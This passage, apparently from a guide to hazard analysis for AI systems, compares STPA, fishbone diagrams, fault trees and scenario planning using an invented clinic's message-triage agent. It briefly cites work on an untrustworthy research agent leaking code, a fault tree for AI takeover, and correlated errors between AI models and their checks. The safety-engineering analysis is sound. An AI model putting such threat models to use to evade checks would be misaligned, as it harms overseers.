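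The final step is to find loss scenarios, the reasons someone might take an unsafe control action. These often involve feedback. In the clinic's diagram, an arrow runs from the agent to the nurse, but no arrow shows whether she has acted on a flag. This gap contributes to problems with flags that arrive after five, flags that she opens and forgets, and flags that pile up while she is ill. A SWIFT team might put these in three rows with three recommendations. With the diagram, the team could recommend keeping every flag open until someone records what they did, and alerting another person if nobody has done so within half an hour.

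Even a small STPA produces a lot of material. *PHASE*, a guideline for using STPA on AI that forms part of *From Silos to Systems*, suggests starting with only four or five control actions. With four types of unsafe control action for each, that makes 16 to 20 possibilities. According to the guideline, an analyst can usually find two to five loss scenarios for each possibility, so a first attempt could produce 32 to 100 scenarios.

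The analysts also need to be comfortable with diagrams of control and feedback, which few clinic staff have had reason to learn. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* describes a pilot study of service reliability at Google that took two engineers five months of part-time work. Google could probably have prevented at least four major incidents if it had known at the start about the defects they found. A clinic can't spare two people for that long, though its system is also much smaller than Google's. Since STPA does not estimate likelihood, a team that wants to rank its findings has to do so separately.

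### What studies on AI have found

Rismani and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of what AI developers think of FMEA and STPA. Between June and August 2022, they interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining each method, using the example of a car tyre for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA. Participants then discussed the method for ten minutes and considered how they might apply it to a system they had assessed. The interviewer alternated the order of the methods.

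Participants strongly agreed that FMEA and STPA would give useful structure to work that was often improvised. Many already knew something like FMEA, but noticed that it offers no systematic way to think about how people interact with a system. One researcher doubted that anyone could divide a large model into functions, because its abilities are spread throughout the model. Participants liked that STPA starts from the people who could lose something, and thought it was better at showing how a model fits into a larger decision. But they expected it to take more training, and wanted evidence that it worked before investing in it.

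These are first impressions from people with no expertise in safety engineering, most of them at large multinational companies. Nobody carried out an analysis, so the study can't show which method finds more hazards, and it did not cover SWIFT. Its most useful finding for a SWIFT leader is the obstacles to using such methods. Participants said that product teams are rewarded for launching products, and one product manager thought companies would have to hire "an entirely new type of person" to do this work.

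*Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic, 2022), a smaller study, found similar obstacles in interviews with eight people, most of them in industry or consulting. One had tried a new method of hazard analysis at a company, which valued the thinking it encouraged but found it too complicated for the team's schedule. Others said that software changes too quickly for meticulous analysis. Teams mainly used formal methods where regulation required them, and kept their records in spreadsheets. Martelaro and colleagues approached 37 people and suspect that some were reluctant to discuss known risks because of legal liability. The eight who agreed may therefore work at more open companies than most.

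Both studies support the case for a method that a team can learn in an hour and finish in a day, but neither shows that such a method would find enough hazards.

Rismani went on to lead the work on *PHASE*. *From Silos to Systems*, which first appeared in 2024 and has since been revised, applies STPA to three systems of very different kinds:

- a linear regression model, under development in the Netherlands, that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies
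- a reinforcement learning system, under development in Canada, that adjusts insulin doses without a person approving each one
- text-to-image models that artists use for storyboards

The researchers used a meeting and a published paper as sources for the sepsis model, and eight interviews and a 15-person workshop for the image models. The lead author then did the analysis, drawing three control diagrams for each system, and checked the hazards against the literature and with experts.

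The basic steps of STPA worked for all three systems, but the researchers had to adapt some of them. They added privacy and creativity to the list of losses, alongside life and property. They also found that an AI system's place in the diagram can change. The sepsis warning is feedback if doctors are free to ignore it, but the warning system becomes a controller if the hospital requires them to act on it. The researchers also added a type of loss scenario in which retraining or wider use changes a model's abilities and the safeguards no longer fit.

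One hazard was that a doctor could misdiagnose a baby after trusting or misreading an imperfect alert. *From Silos to Systems* points out that an audit of the model alone would not reveal this, since the model's accuracy could be acceptable. This is a good reason to study the whole system, but not to prefer STPA to SWIFT, because a SWIFT team could find the same hazard by asking "What if the doctor trusts a false alarm?" The researchers also compared STPA with FMEA on text-to-image models and judged STPA more structured and better at including context, but they give no count of what each method found.

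In the revised version, the researchers acknowledge that the results depend on the analyst, who may leave out social factors. They suggest having several people analyse the same system and compare their lists. None of the three cases involved an agent. The researchers expect the diagrams to help with agents too, by showing where people lack control, but this is untested.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies STPA to an imagined AI company where an agent that may not be trustworthy helps with research and could leak sensitive code. The paper concludes that STPA can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss. This cautious wording is justified, because the paper worked through only a few unsafe control actions as examples and had no second team brainstorming about the same system for comparison.

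The paper's criticism of current practice is easier to check. It notes that the leading AI companies' safety frameworks mention workshops and expert discussions but describe no systematic method for identifying hazards. It also suggests that a systematic method would let language models do more of the analysis. That could reduce the cost of STPA, although experts would still need to correct the results.

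### Why a review for AGI companies left SWIFT out

Koessler and Schuett's review is the best-known attempt to choose among these methods for AI. It is written for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at least as well as people on a wide variety of cognitive tasks. They started with the techniques in the IEC catalogue, added others from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and narrowed the list from more than 100 to ten. They favoured techniques that can handle complex interactions, combine different people's views and clarify future developments. They based their selection on argument and existing literature, not on trials with AI systems.

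They preferred the fishbone method, one of the ten, to SWIFT. A team writes an unwanted event at the head of a fish-shaped diagram and draws a bone for each category of cause, such as people, equipment, methods or management. It then keeps asking "why?" until the answers are no longer useful. In an example from aviation, the event is a tyre failure. One cause under "equipment" is mismatched tyres, and they were mismatched because someone replaced an old tyre with a newer version.

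The clinic could put "An urgent message goes unread all weekend" at the head of a fishbone diagram. Under "people", the team would write that the nurse had gone home. By repeatedly asking why, the team would find that this mattered because nobody else sees the flags, and that nobody else sees them because the clinic planned the system for weekdays. A patient could still write on a Saturday because the message form never closes. That last answer suggests a simple remedy, such as closing the form at weekends, which a team might not find if it stopped at the nurse's working hours.

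The fishbone method has no predetermined guidewords, but that is a weak reason to prefer it over SWIFT, because a SWIFT leader can rewrite the guidewords for each study or use none. The fishbone method also needs categories, and Koessler and Schuett warn that a team that leaves out an important category will miss its causes. The fishbone diagram is an advantage, but a SWIFT team can draw one for the few worst rows of its table.

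A fishbone diagram starts from an event the team already fears, so it works better alongside SWIFT than as a substitute for it. What-if questions can reveal other events for the team to diagram.

Koessler and Schuett left out HAZOP and FMEA mainly because both come from hardware reliability and may be too simple for catastrophic AI risks, which involve complex interactions. They are partly right. The clinic would not easily find the problem with the cough rule using either method, because the manager, the agent and the nurse all act sensibly and the harm comes from how their actions combine over several months.

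But the same objection applies to two methods that Koessler and Schuett recommend. They acknowledge that the fishbone method can't represent feedback loops and that bow-tie analysis ignores interactions between causes, consequences and controls. They include both methods for being simple, quick and visual. Complexity alone therefore can't explain why they left out HAZOP and FMEA. The case against those two also depends on their overlap with the simpler diagrams.

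The criteria also fit a clinic poorly. Koessler and Schuett excluded techniques for making sure that people perform routine tasks reliably, because they saw no routine task at an AGI company that could cause a catastrophe if someone did it wrong. At the clinic, opening the flags is a routine task, and a patient could die if the nurse forgets one. Koessler and Schuett say companies should reconsider these techniques if employees start overseeing dangerous AI systems. They say the same of many techniques they excluded for their origins in hardware, if hardware becomes more critical to safety.

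Koessler and Schuett recommend STPA, but only at the weakest of their three levels of recommendation. STPA's inventors claim that it finds more causes than other methods, but Koessler and Schuett describe this advantage as contested, since STPA may find different causes instead of additional ones. Because STPA is slow to learn and apply, they advise companies to start with a bow-tie diagram and save STPA for complex issues.

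### Choosing a method

It makes sense for an organisation to follow a similar order with SWIFT, using it first to survey the whole system and then applying a more detailed method to the sections where the harm could be severe or the control is complex. Card, Ward and Clarkson suggested much the same for hospitals. Suppose SWIFT takes the clinic two hours per section and STPA takes 20. Using STPA on all four sections would take 80 hours, while using SWIFT on all four and STPA on one would take 28.

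The choice of detailed method depends on the section of the system. HAZOP suits a section where information or material passes from one part to another and everyone agrees on what should arrive. FMEA suits work that follows fixed steps, when the organisation needs to rank many small failures. STPA is the better choice where several people or programs direct each other, especially if one of them is an AI agent.

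STPA is the right method for the clinic's urgent messages, because the manager, the supplier, the agent and the nurse all influence which patients get help. If the clinic can't find anyone who knows STPA, it could do a HAZOP of the flag's path in an afternoon. That would still reveal problems such as the message that doesn't fit on the screen, but it would be less likely to reveal the cough rule.

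The leader can choose which sections to study in detail before the first SWIFT session, because the system description already shows where somebody could die and how many people and programs share control. The clinic should not base this choice on the number of rows in its SWIFT log. Three rows about urgent messages are a stronger reason to use a second method than thirty about duplicate bookings, and a short log may only mean that the team missed most of the hazards.

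## How it compares with fault tree analysis

In fault tree analysis, analysts start from one harmful event and work backwards to the combinations of causes that could produce it. A SWIFT team works forwards from many small departures from what is expected ("What if the nurse is on the telephone?") to whatever harm might follow. SWIFT covers a whole system roughly, whereas a fault tree covers a single event in detail and can be used to estimate how likely it is.

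*Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) dates fault tree analysis to 1961, when engineers used it on a missile launch control system. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) identifies its first large-scale use as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study. The Reactor Safety Study also used event trees, which, like SWIFT, work forwards from an event to its consequences. An event tree begins with one initiating event, such as a power cut, and splits at each safeguard into a branch where it works and a branch where it fails. Each branch has a probability, which a SWIFT log sheet doesn't provide.

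### The clinic's tree

Suppose the invented clinic has acted on two of its SWIFT recommendations. It has added a keyword filter, which flags any message containing a listed phrase such as "chest pain", and arranged for somebody to watch the queue of flagged messages when the nurse is off duty. The manager now wants to know how often an urgent message would still go unseen for more than an hour.

That becomes the top event, the failure the tree has to explain. At the bottom are the basic events, which the analysts don't break down any further. Gates connect the levels. An AND gate means that the event above it happens only if all the events below it happen, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. With invented probabilities for each urgent message, the clinic's tree looks like this:

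- **Top event: nobody sees an urgent message in time** (OR gate)
  - **Nothing flags the message** (AND gate)
    - The agent misses the urgency: 0.02
    - The keyword filter misses it: 0.10
  - **Nobody is watching the queue:** 0.005

A cut set is a group of basic events that together cause the top event. It is minimal if every event in the group is needed to cause the top event. The clinic's tree has two minimal cut sets. One contains only the unwatched queue, and the other contains the agent's miss and the filter's miss. Even without numbers, the team can see that one lapse in watching the queue is enough to cause the failure, whereas a miss by the agent causes it only if the filter also misses.

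Jahanian gives the general probability formula for each gate. For an AND gate it is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

If A and B are independent, B is equally likely whether or not A has happened, so the formula becomes P(A) × P(B). For an OR gate it is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

The subtraction avoids double-counting the cases where both events happen. When all the probabilities are small, analysts often leave it out and add up the probabilities of the minimal cut sets. Any error from this rare-event approximation makes the answer too high.

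If the agent and the filter fail independently, the chance that both miss an urgent message is 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002. Adding the unwatched queue gives

0.002 + 0.005 − (0.002 × 0.005) = 0.00699,

or about 0.007 per urgent message. At 8 urgent messages a day, every day of the year, the clinic gets 2,920 of them. (The earlier figure of 2,080 left out weekends.) About 20 a year would go unseen for more than an hour.

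### When the agent and the filter miss the same messages

Multiplying 0.02 by 0.10 assumes that the filter is as good at catching the messages the agent misses as it is at catching all the others. Suppose instead that it misses 60 per cent of them. The chance that both fail is then 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.012, and the top event has a probability of

0.012 + 0.005 − (0.012 × 0.005) ≈ 0.017.

That is just under 50 unseen messages a year instead of 20, even though the agent still misses 2 per cent of all urgent messages and the filter still misses 10 per cent. Testing the two separately would therefore never reveal the problem. The IT worker would have to run the filter on messages that the agent had missed, and finding 50 of those would take about 2,500 urgent test messages.

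Engineers call this common-cause failure, and they often measure it with a beta factor, the share of a component's failures whose cause also disables its backups. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) gives a typical range of 1 to 10 per cent for well-designed redundant equipment, and more when the components share their design, environment or maintenance. About 56 per cent of the agent's misses would have to come from shared causes for the clinic's filter to miss 60 per cent of what the agent misses.

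A much smaller share can also matter. Jahanian analyses an industrial safety system with two identical valves, each with a 0.0066 chance of being out of order when needed. Treating the valves as independent, he calculates that the system fails with a probability of about 0.000045, and that 95 per cent of this comes from both valves failing at once. If 5 per cent of each valve's failures had a shared cause, such as a mechanic fitting the wrong seal to both, the system would fail about eight times as often. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the protection of the Large Hadron Collider, makes the general point that when independent failures are rare, even a small common cause can dominate the result.

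Dependence has the opposite effect under an OR gate. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives the example of two steps that each fail 5 per cent of the time. Given the correlation measured between them, the chance that both fail rises from 0.0025 to 0.0167, but the chance that at least one fails falls from 0.0975 to 0.0833, because more of the failures coincide. Analysts therefore need to look for shared causes mainly under the AND gates, where a safeguard is supposed to make up for another part's failure.

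### Why an AI model and its check tend to fail together

Some inputs are difficult for any checker. A patient having a heart attack might write "I feel a bit odd and my arm is heavy". The agent may not classify this as urgent, and the message contains none of the filter's phrases. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-defence program, and the programs failed on the same test cases far more often than chance would explain.

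In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. In a million test cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. The clinic would have the same weakness if one person wrote both the agent's list of symptoms and the filter's list of phrases, because a symptom missing from one would probably be missing from the other.

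Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from groups of three programs, the average number of failures per million cases fell from 387 to 131. The clinic's filter would also help, even in the pessimistic case, by keeping the number of unseen messages just under 50 a year. Without it, the agent's misses and the unwatched queue would leave about 73 unseen.

Using a second AI model as the check might be no better. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on average, against 13 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77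 between the forecasting errors of three leading companies' models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

The keyword filter works very differently from a language model, so the invented 60 per cent may be too pessimistic. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) found that a rule-based filter and a language model missed the same dangerous actions by AI agents about as often as independence would predict, while two language models missed the same actions much more often. But Yang tested actions by software, and it is unclear whether the result would hold for patients who play down their symptoms.

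*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that different AI models can fail together if they work from the same faulty evidence, like the hospital staff who all relied on one wrong prescription. A better check would use other evidence. In the collider example, one system can detect a magnet fault from the magnet's electrical signals before the beam has moved much, and another can detect the beam going off course. The clinic could add a compulsory question to its message form, "Could this be an emergency?", and send every "yes" to the nurse, though this would help only with patients who know they are in danger.

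### Where AI strains the method

In a standard fault tree, each basic event either happens or doesn't. *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025) describes the usual notation, which marks a failed part with 1 and a working part with 0. This suits a valve better than an AI agent like the clinic's, which might flag a message after 50 minutes or leave the chest pain out of its summary. The analysts have to decide what counts as a failure. If they set the limit at one hour, the tree treats a message seen after 61 minutes the same as one that nobody ever sees. The clinic could draw separate trees for "seen late" and "never seen", since the second is much more dangerous.

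The probabilities are also uncertain. If the IT worker tested the agent on 300 urgent messages and it missed 6, the estimated miss rate would be 0.02, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.007 to 0.043. With the other two numbers unchanged, there could be anywhere from about 27 to 90 unseen messages a year.

A model update could suddenly change the true rate. If the agent's miss rate doubled to 0.04, the total would rise to about 84. Changes can also affect several basic events at once. Suppose the clinic tells the agent to flag anything remotely worrying, which halves its miss rate to 0.01. The nurse then gets so many flags that the chance of her reaching an urgent message too late rises from 0.005 to 0.02. Although the agent misses fewer messages, the number not seen in time rises from just under 50 a year to about 76. An analyst would get the right total from the tree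 only if they thought to change both numbers.

Analysts can represent such connections with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event's probability can depend on other events. They can combine experts' judgements with data in the network and revise the estimates as new evidence comes in. But networks for large systems can become complex to build and compute, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025). The clinic might do better to keep its small tree and recalculate it after each model update.

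A more serious difficulty is that the tree may omit causes. Jackson and colleagues note that classical risk assessment assumes people can broadly specify the failure modes in advance. They think this assumption fits language models poorly, partly because a model can fail without its output looking wrong.

The effect of leaving something out of the tree depends on where it belongs. Suppose a software fault keeps one flag in 100 from reaching the nurse's screen. Adding this event under the top OR gate would raise the total from just under 50 to about 78. If a third of the patients telephone when they get no answer within the hour, and the tree omits this safeguard, its total will be higher than the number who come to harm.

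### Quantified risk models of AI

Published fault trees for particular AI deployments are hard to find. Koessler and Schuett mention a 2017 fault tree for a takeover by a superintelligent AI, although they doubt that fault trees alone can provide deep insight into catastrophic risks. Researchers have recently used the method's logic in broader models.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-step method for estimating the harm from general-purpose AI. To find the probability that a harmful chain of events succeeds, an analyst starts with the outcome and splits it into its necessary or sufficient parts, which the paper calls "a process akin to Fault Tree Analysis". The analyst keeps splitting until an expert can estimate each part. More detail isn't always better, because a detailed model will inevitably leave out some routes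 that an expert judging the whole step may allow for.

A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine kinds of cyber attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model calculates

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

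In an invented example, 10 groups each make 20 attempts a year, succeed 5 per cent of the time and cause $100,000 of damage per success, so the expected damage is $1 million a year. Each attack consists of steps that must all succeed, so the model multiplies their probabilities, as an AND gate would. The experts estimate each step's probability assuming that the previous step has succeeded, which allows for some dependence between steps. When any one of several techniques would be enough for a step, the model combines their probabilities with the OR formula and treats the techniques as independent.

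The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who accepted gave estimates for one of the models, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. For the other models, the researchers used five simulated experts with different backgrounds, all run on the same language model, and had a human expert review the estimates of AI's effect. On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. The two groups' estimates of how much AI increased the total risk could differ more than tenfold. The simulated experts agreed with each other more than the humans did, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because all five ran on the same language model.

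In the report, the best AI available in October 2025 increased the estimated loss in seven of the nine models, with the largest increase in phishing by amateurs. It decreased the loss in the other two, which seems hard to believe. The researchers suggest that the simulated experts expected AI tools to cause some friction for the attackers in those two models. The simulated experts also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline estimates, which lowered the average. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and consider the models more useful for showing experts where they disagree.

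*From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a particular deployment, with models of a warehouse robot and a banking agent. It uses a Markov model, in which a system moves at certain rates between states such as "safe", "compromised", "contained" and "catastrophic". The model includes timing, which a simple fault tree leaves out. In the warehouse example, a fault spreads from a sensor to the robot's movements, and the controls reduce the probability of a catastrophe within 0.75 seconds by a factor of about 1.5. The final risk score of 2,563,283 has no unit, and Karim and colleagues intend such scores only for comparisons. Both systems are illustrations, so there are no real losses to check the scores against.

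Jackson and colleagues also describe an approach that avoids precise numbers, a framework by Wisakanto and colleagues called Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) for AI. Its users trace the routes from a system's characteristics to harm, forwards and backwards, and they place each risk in a broad band and write down the assumptions behind it. Jackson and colleagues call this approach "robust and defensible", but Wisakanto is a co-author of their paper. The paper is partly based on a workshop with 22 experts, and in it they report that there is still no consensus on the best way to model AI risk.

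The clinic can adapt the methods from all of this work, but none of it includes a miss rate for the clinic's own agent. To measure that rate, the IT worker still has to test the agent on urgent messages and count how many it misses.

### From the log to the tree

A team that has finished a SWIFT study already has most of what it needs for a fault tree. The top events can come from the consequences column of the log sheet, and the basic events from the what-if column. The safeguards column shows where the AND gates belong, because harm follows only if the what-if event occurs and the safeguard also fails. If a row lists no safeguard, its what-if event goes directly under an OR gate. The clinic would draw a tree only for its one or two worst consequences, since each tree needs numbers that take time to collect.

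The manager can then use the tree to choose between recommendations. The table compares three possible changes to the invented clinic's system by the number of urgent messages that would go unseen each year. The first set of figures assumes that the agent and the filter fail independently, and the second assumes that the filter misses 60 per cent of what the agent misses.

| Change | Independent failures | Filter misses 60% of the agent's misses |
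|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 49 |
| Halve the agent's miss rate | 18 | 32 |
| Halve the time when nobody watches the queue | 13 | 42 |
| Have a receptionist read the unflagged messages every half hour and find 80 per cent of the urgent ones | 16 | 22 |

If the failures are independent, the clinic should first improve the cover for the queue. If they are not, that change is the least useful of the three, and the clinic should first have somebody read the unflagged messages. A SWIFT team could easily recommend all three changes without knowing which to do first. The tree also shows that the choice depends on how often the filter catches what the agent misses, so the clinic should measure that before spending money on any of them.

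While building the tree, the team may also find questions for the next SWIFT session. For example, the IT worker might look for a probability for "nobody is watching the queue" and learn that the person on call can't open the queue from home. The team should add this new hazard to the log and work out its consequences.

### Hazards that nobody listed

A fault tree analyzes only the hazard chosen as its top event. However accurate the clinic's tree is, it would not cover the patient whose blood test nobody booked, because the hospital's request for the test was never an urgent message. If a workshop finds only about a third of the hazards, nobody will build trees for most of the others.

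Working backwards from an event the team has already named can reveal a cause they haven't listed. For example, analysts who ask what else could leave an urgent message unseen may realize that the flag might never reach the screen. However, they can add only causes that someone on the team can think of.

The clinic can partly check for missing causes by comparing the tree's prediction with the actual count. If the tree predicts 49 unseen messages a year and they occur independently, the actual count should fall between about 35 and 63 in 95 years out of 100. A count of 80 would suggest that a probability is wrong or a cause is missing, but wouldn't show which. A count of 30 would offer limited reassurance, because the clinic is least likely to hear about messages that both the agent and the filter miss.

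## How it compares with scenario planning

When the invented clinic draws a fault tree or holds a SWIFT session, it assumes an outside world much like today's, in which patients write their own messages and the supplier keeps the agent running. In scenario planning, an organisation imagines several versions of that outside world and checks whether its plans would work in each. The word "scenario" has other meanings in SWIFT sessions and in European AI regulation.

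### Three meanings of "scenario"

In a SWIFT study, a scenario is a chain of events in or around the system. For example, this week the agent could treat an urgent message as routine, and nobody would read it until Monday.

In scenario planning, a scenario is a plausible future of the outside world, such as one in which most patients have AI agents that write to the clinic for them. It does not have to include an accident, and it may be good for the clinic.

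Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a company that signs up identifies the large-scale risks of its model, such as help with chemical weapons or major cyberattacks. It develops "systemic risk scenarios" for each risk, uses them to model the risk, and then estimates how probable and how severe the harm would be. A scenario here is a route from a model to a disaster, for example a criminal gang using the model to shut down a water company. The chapter leaves the number of scenarios and their level of detail to the company, as long as both are appropriate.

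These scenarios affect how much testing a model gets. Testers have to be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who misuse it in the scenario. A company may also skip independent outside testing for a risk if the new model is no more dangerous than an earlier one that counts as safe. One of the conditions is that the company foresees no materially different scenario, so a company that thinks of fewer scenarios could face less scrutiny. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations don't systematically list misuse scenarios.

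CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the code is voluntary. It is also meant for the developers of the most advanced models, so the clinic has no duties under it.

### How scenario planning works

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, used scenarios in the 1950s to think about nuclear war. Planners at the oil company Shell later adapted the method for business. They became famous because they had given Shell's managers a scenario in which oil prices rose sharply before the 1973 oil crisis happened.

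In a common variant of scenario planning, which Koessler and Schuett call "scenario analysis", an organisation combines the two most important driving forces into four futures. The invented clinic could do this in five steps.

Scenario planning starts with a **focal question**, usually about a decision that will be hard to reverse. For example, one of the clinic's two receptionists retires next spring, and the focal question is whether the clinic should leave her post empty and sign a three-year contract for the agent.

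Next, it lists the **driving forces**, the outside events and trends that could change the answer. These might include the supplier's finances, the price of rival agents, new laws, patients' trust in AI, and the software patients use themselves.

The clinic then picks the **critical uncertainties**, the forces that matter most and are hardest to predict. Suppose the two it picks are whether the supplier will keep the model available and who will write the messages.

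Combining them gives a small set of **contrasting futures**:

| | Patients write their own messages | Patients' AI agents write most messages |
|---|---|---|
| **The supplier keeps the model available** | Much like today | The clinic's agent handles 1,200 messages a day |
| **The supplier withdraws the model** | Staff answer 400 messages a day by hand | Staff answer 1,200 messages a day by hand |

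Someone writes a short story about how each future came about. In the bottom-right future, for example, a competitor might buy the supplier in 2027 and close its service, while phone makers put an agent in every handset. Writing the story helps expose contradictions that can be missed in a table.

Finally, the clinic **tests its plan** in each future. At three minutes a message, one receptionist can answer 160 messages in an eight-hour day. If the supplier withdraws the model and patients still write their own messages, 240 of the day's 400 would wait, including about 5 of the 8 urgent ones if she takes them in order of arrival. With two receptionists, only 1 or 2 urgent messages would wait. But with 1,200 messages a day, two receptionists would still leave about 6 of the 8 urgent ones unanswered. Keeping the second post therefore helps a lot in one future and very little in the other. A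 replacement agent that the clinic has already tested would help in both.

The test can also reveal a weakness in a safeguard. In a future where patients' software agents fill in the message form, the agents would answer the required question "Could this be an emergency?", possibly without asking the patient.

The clinic can now compare its original plan with a more flexible one, in which it signs a one-year contract, fills both posts and keeps a tested backup agent. These are invented costs over three years, in thousands of pounds:

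| Future | Three-year contract, one receptionist | One-year contract, two receptionists, backup agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model available, patients write | 150 | 210 |
| Model available, patients' agents write | 180 | 230 |
| Model withdrawn, patients write | 310 | 220 |
| Model withdrawn, patients' agents write | 400 | 240 |

Nobody knows how likely each future is, but the clinic can work out how likely a withdrawal would have to be for the flexible plan to pay off. If patients and their agents are equally likely to be writing the messages, the original plan saves £55,000 on average when the model stays available and costs £125,000 more when it doesn't. The two plans cost the same on average when

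55 × (1 − p) = 125 × p,

where p is the probability of a withdrawal. This gives p ≈ 0.31. On cost alone, the clinic should choose the flexible plan if it thinks a withdrawal is more likely than that. Since the costs leave out harm to patients, a careful manager would switch at a lower probability.

### The UK government's scenarios for 2030

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* applies the same idea to a whole country. The office developed the five scenarios in 2023, partly for the AI Safety Summit that November, and published them in April 2025. It consulted more than 70 experts from industry, academia and policymaking.

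The scenarios cover five critical uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. With two extreme outcomes for each, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team checked every outcome against every other and removed combinations that made no sense. A future in which AI barely improves but runs most of the economy, for instance, would be hard to explain. This left 13, and the experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

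In "AI 'Wild West'", many different groups run moderately capable systems, and malicious tools spread. In "AI Disappoints", progress is slower than expected, and investors look for other opportunities. The other three futures involve unpredictable open-source models, automation that disrupts the workforce, and a system so general that nobody can test all its uses.

The Government Office for Science wanted officials to use the scenarios to test policies, so it left out anything the UK government might do in response. It also chose not to include a largely favourable future. It admitted that it had worked quickly and might have missed some evidence, and that parts of the scenarios could soon become dated.

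The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced the earlier scenarios in June 2026. The office kept the method but rewrote the evidence and all the narratives. It also made job losses a separate uncertainty, because the old set mixed up how widely people use AI with how AI affects employment. The scores run from 1 to 5. A high security score means AI stays under control, and a high displacement score means AI replaces many workers.

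| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Even in Slow Burn, which has the lowest capability score, AI in 2030 is substantially more capable than in 2026. The office added one new theme, Augmented Growth, to balance risks with opportunities. No future in the older set scored above 3 for cooperation, so officials could not have used that set to test how a policy would fare under close international cooperation.

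The new set also has a gap, because adoption is at least 4 in every future where capability is 3 or more. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that it generally assumes better AI leads to wider use, and that legal or cultural barriers could prevent this. The older set included a future with very capable AI and little use, "Unpredictable Advanced AI". A clinic worried that patients might refuse to deal with an excellent agent could draw on that future.

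The office recommends three exercises. In backcasting, officials choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. In stress testing, they try a policy in all five futures. They can also add a shock, such as a policy that fails, a trend that stops or an event nobody expected.

The scenarios exclude new UK policy, so the clinic can use shocks to add changes in the law. Suppose a new law requires a clinician to read every reply to a message that mentions a symptom. If a quarter of messages mention one and each reply takes a minute to read, the nurse would spend 1 hour 40 minutes a day on this at the current volume, and five hours at 1,200 messages a day.

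The Department of Health and Social Care has adapted the new scenarios for its own work. It assumed high AI capability and asked how the health and care system would deploy and govern AI, and who would benefit. It chose Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, extended them further into the future, and considered what each would mean for patients, staff, equity and the two services. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI industry, and used their answers to refine the scenarios.

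The department's published case study describes this method but not what the department learned about its policies. The department also left out the Slow Burn and Open Frontier futures, so it can't see how a plan would fare if AI turned out less capable than expected. Slow Burn also includes a market correction in 2028 that puts many start-ups out of business, which would matter to any clinic that buys its agent from a small firm.

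### SWIFT and scenario planning side by side

The two methods lead to different kinds of work for the clinic. After the SWIFT study, the IT worker might set up a daily test of the agent and the manager might arrange cover for Friday evenings. After the scenario workshop, the manager might negotiate a shorter contract or ask for six months' notice before the supplier withdraws the model.

| | SWIFT study | Scenario planning |
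|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | The system as it works now, until something relevant changes | From a few months to several years |
| Participants | People who know the system and the work around it | People who decide on strategy, with outsiders who know about technology, law or patients |
| Output | A log of hazards, safeguards and recommendations | A few futures, a revised plan and signs to watch for |
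| Test of success | Later incidents already have a row in the log, and the safeguards work | The plan still works, or the organisation changes it in time, when the outside world changes |

Scenario planning is a poor way to find everyday hazards. A group discussing the AI market of 2030 is unlikely to ask what happens when the nurse opens a flag while on the telephone. A SWIFT team has little reason to question a three-year contract that is causing no harm today. Both methods depend heavily on who takes part. Koessler and Schuett point out that scenario analysis offers no guidance on how to choose or combine driving forces, so a group that overlooks an important force will leave it out of every scenario.

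### Whether it improves decisions

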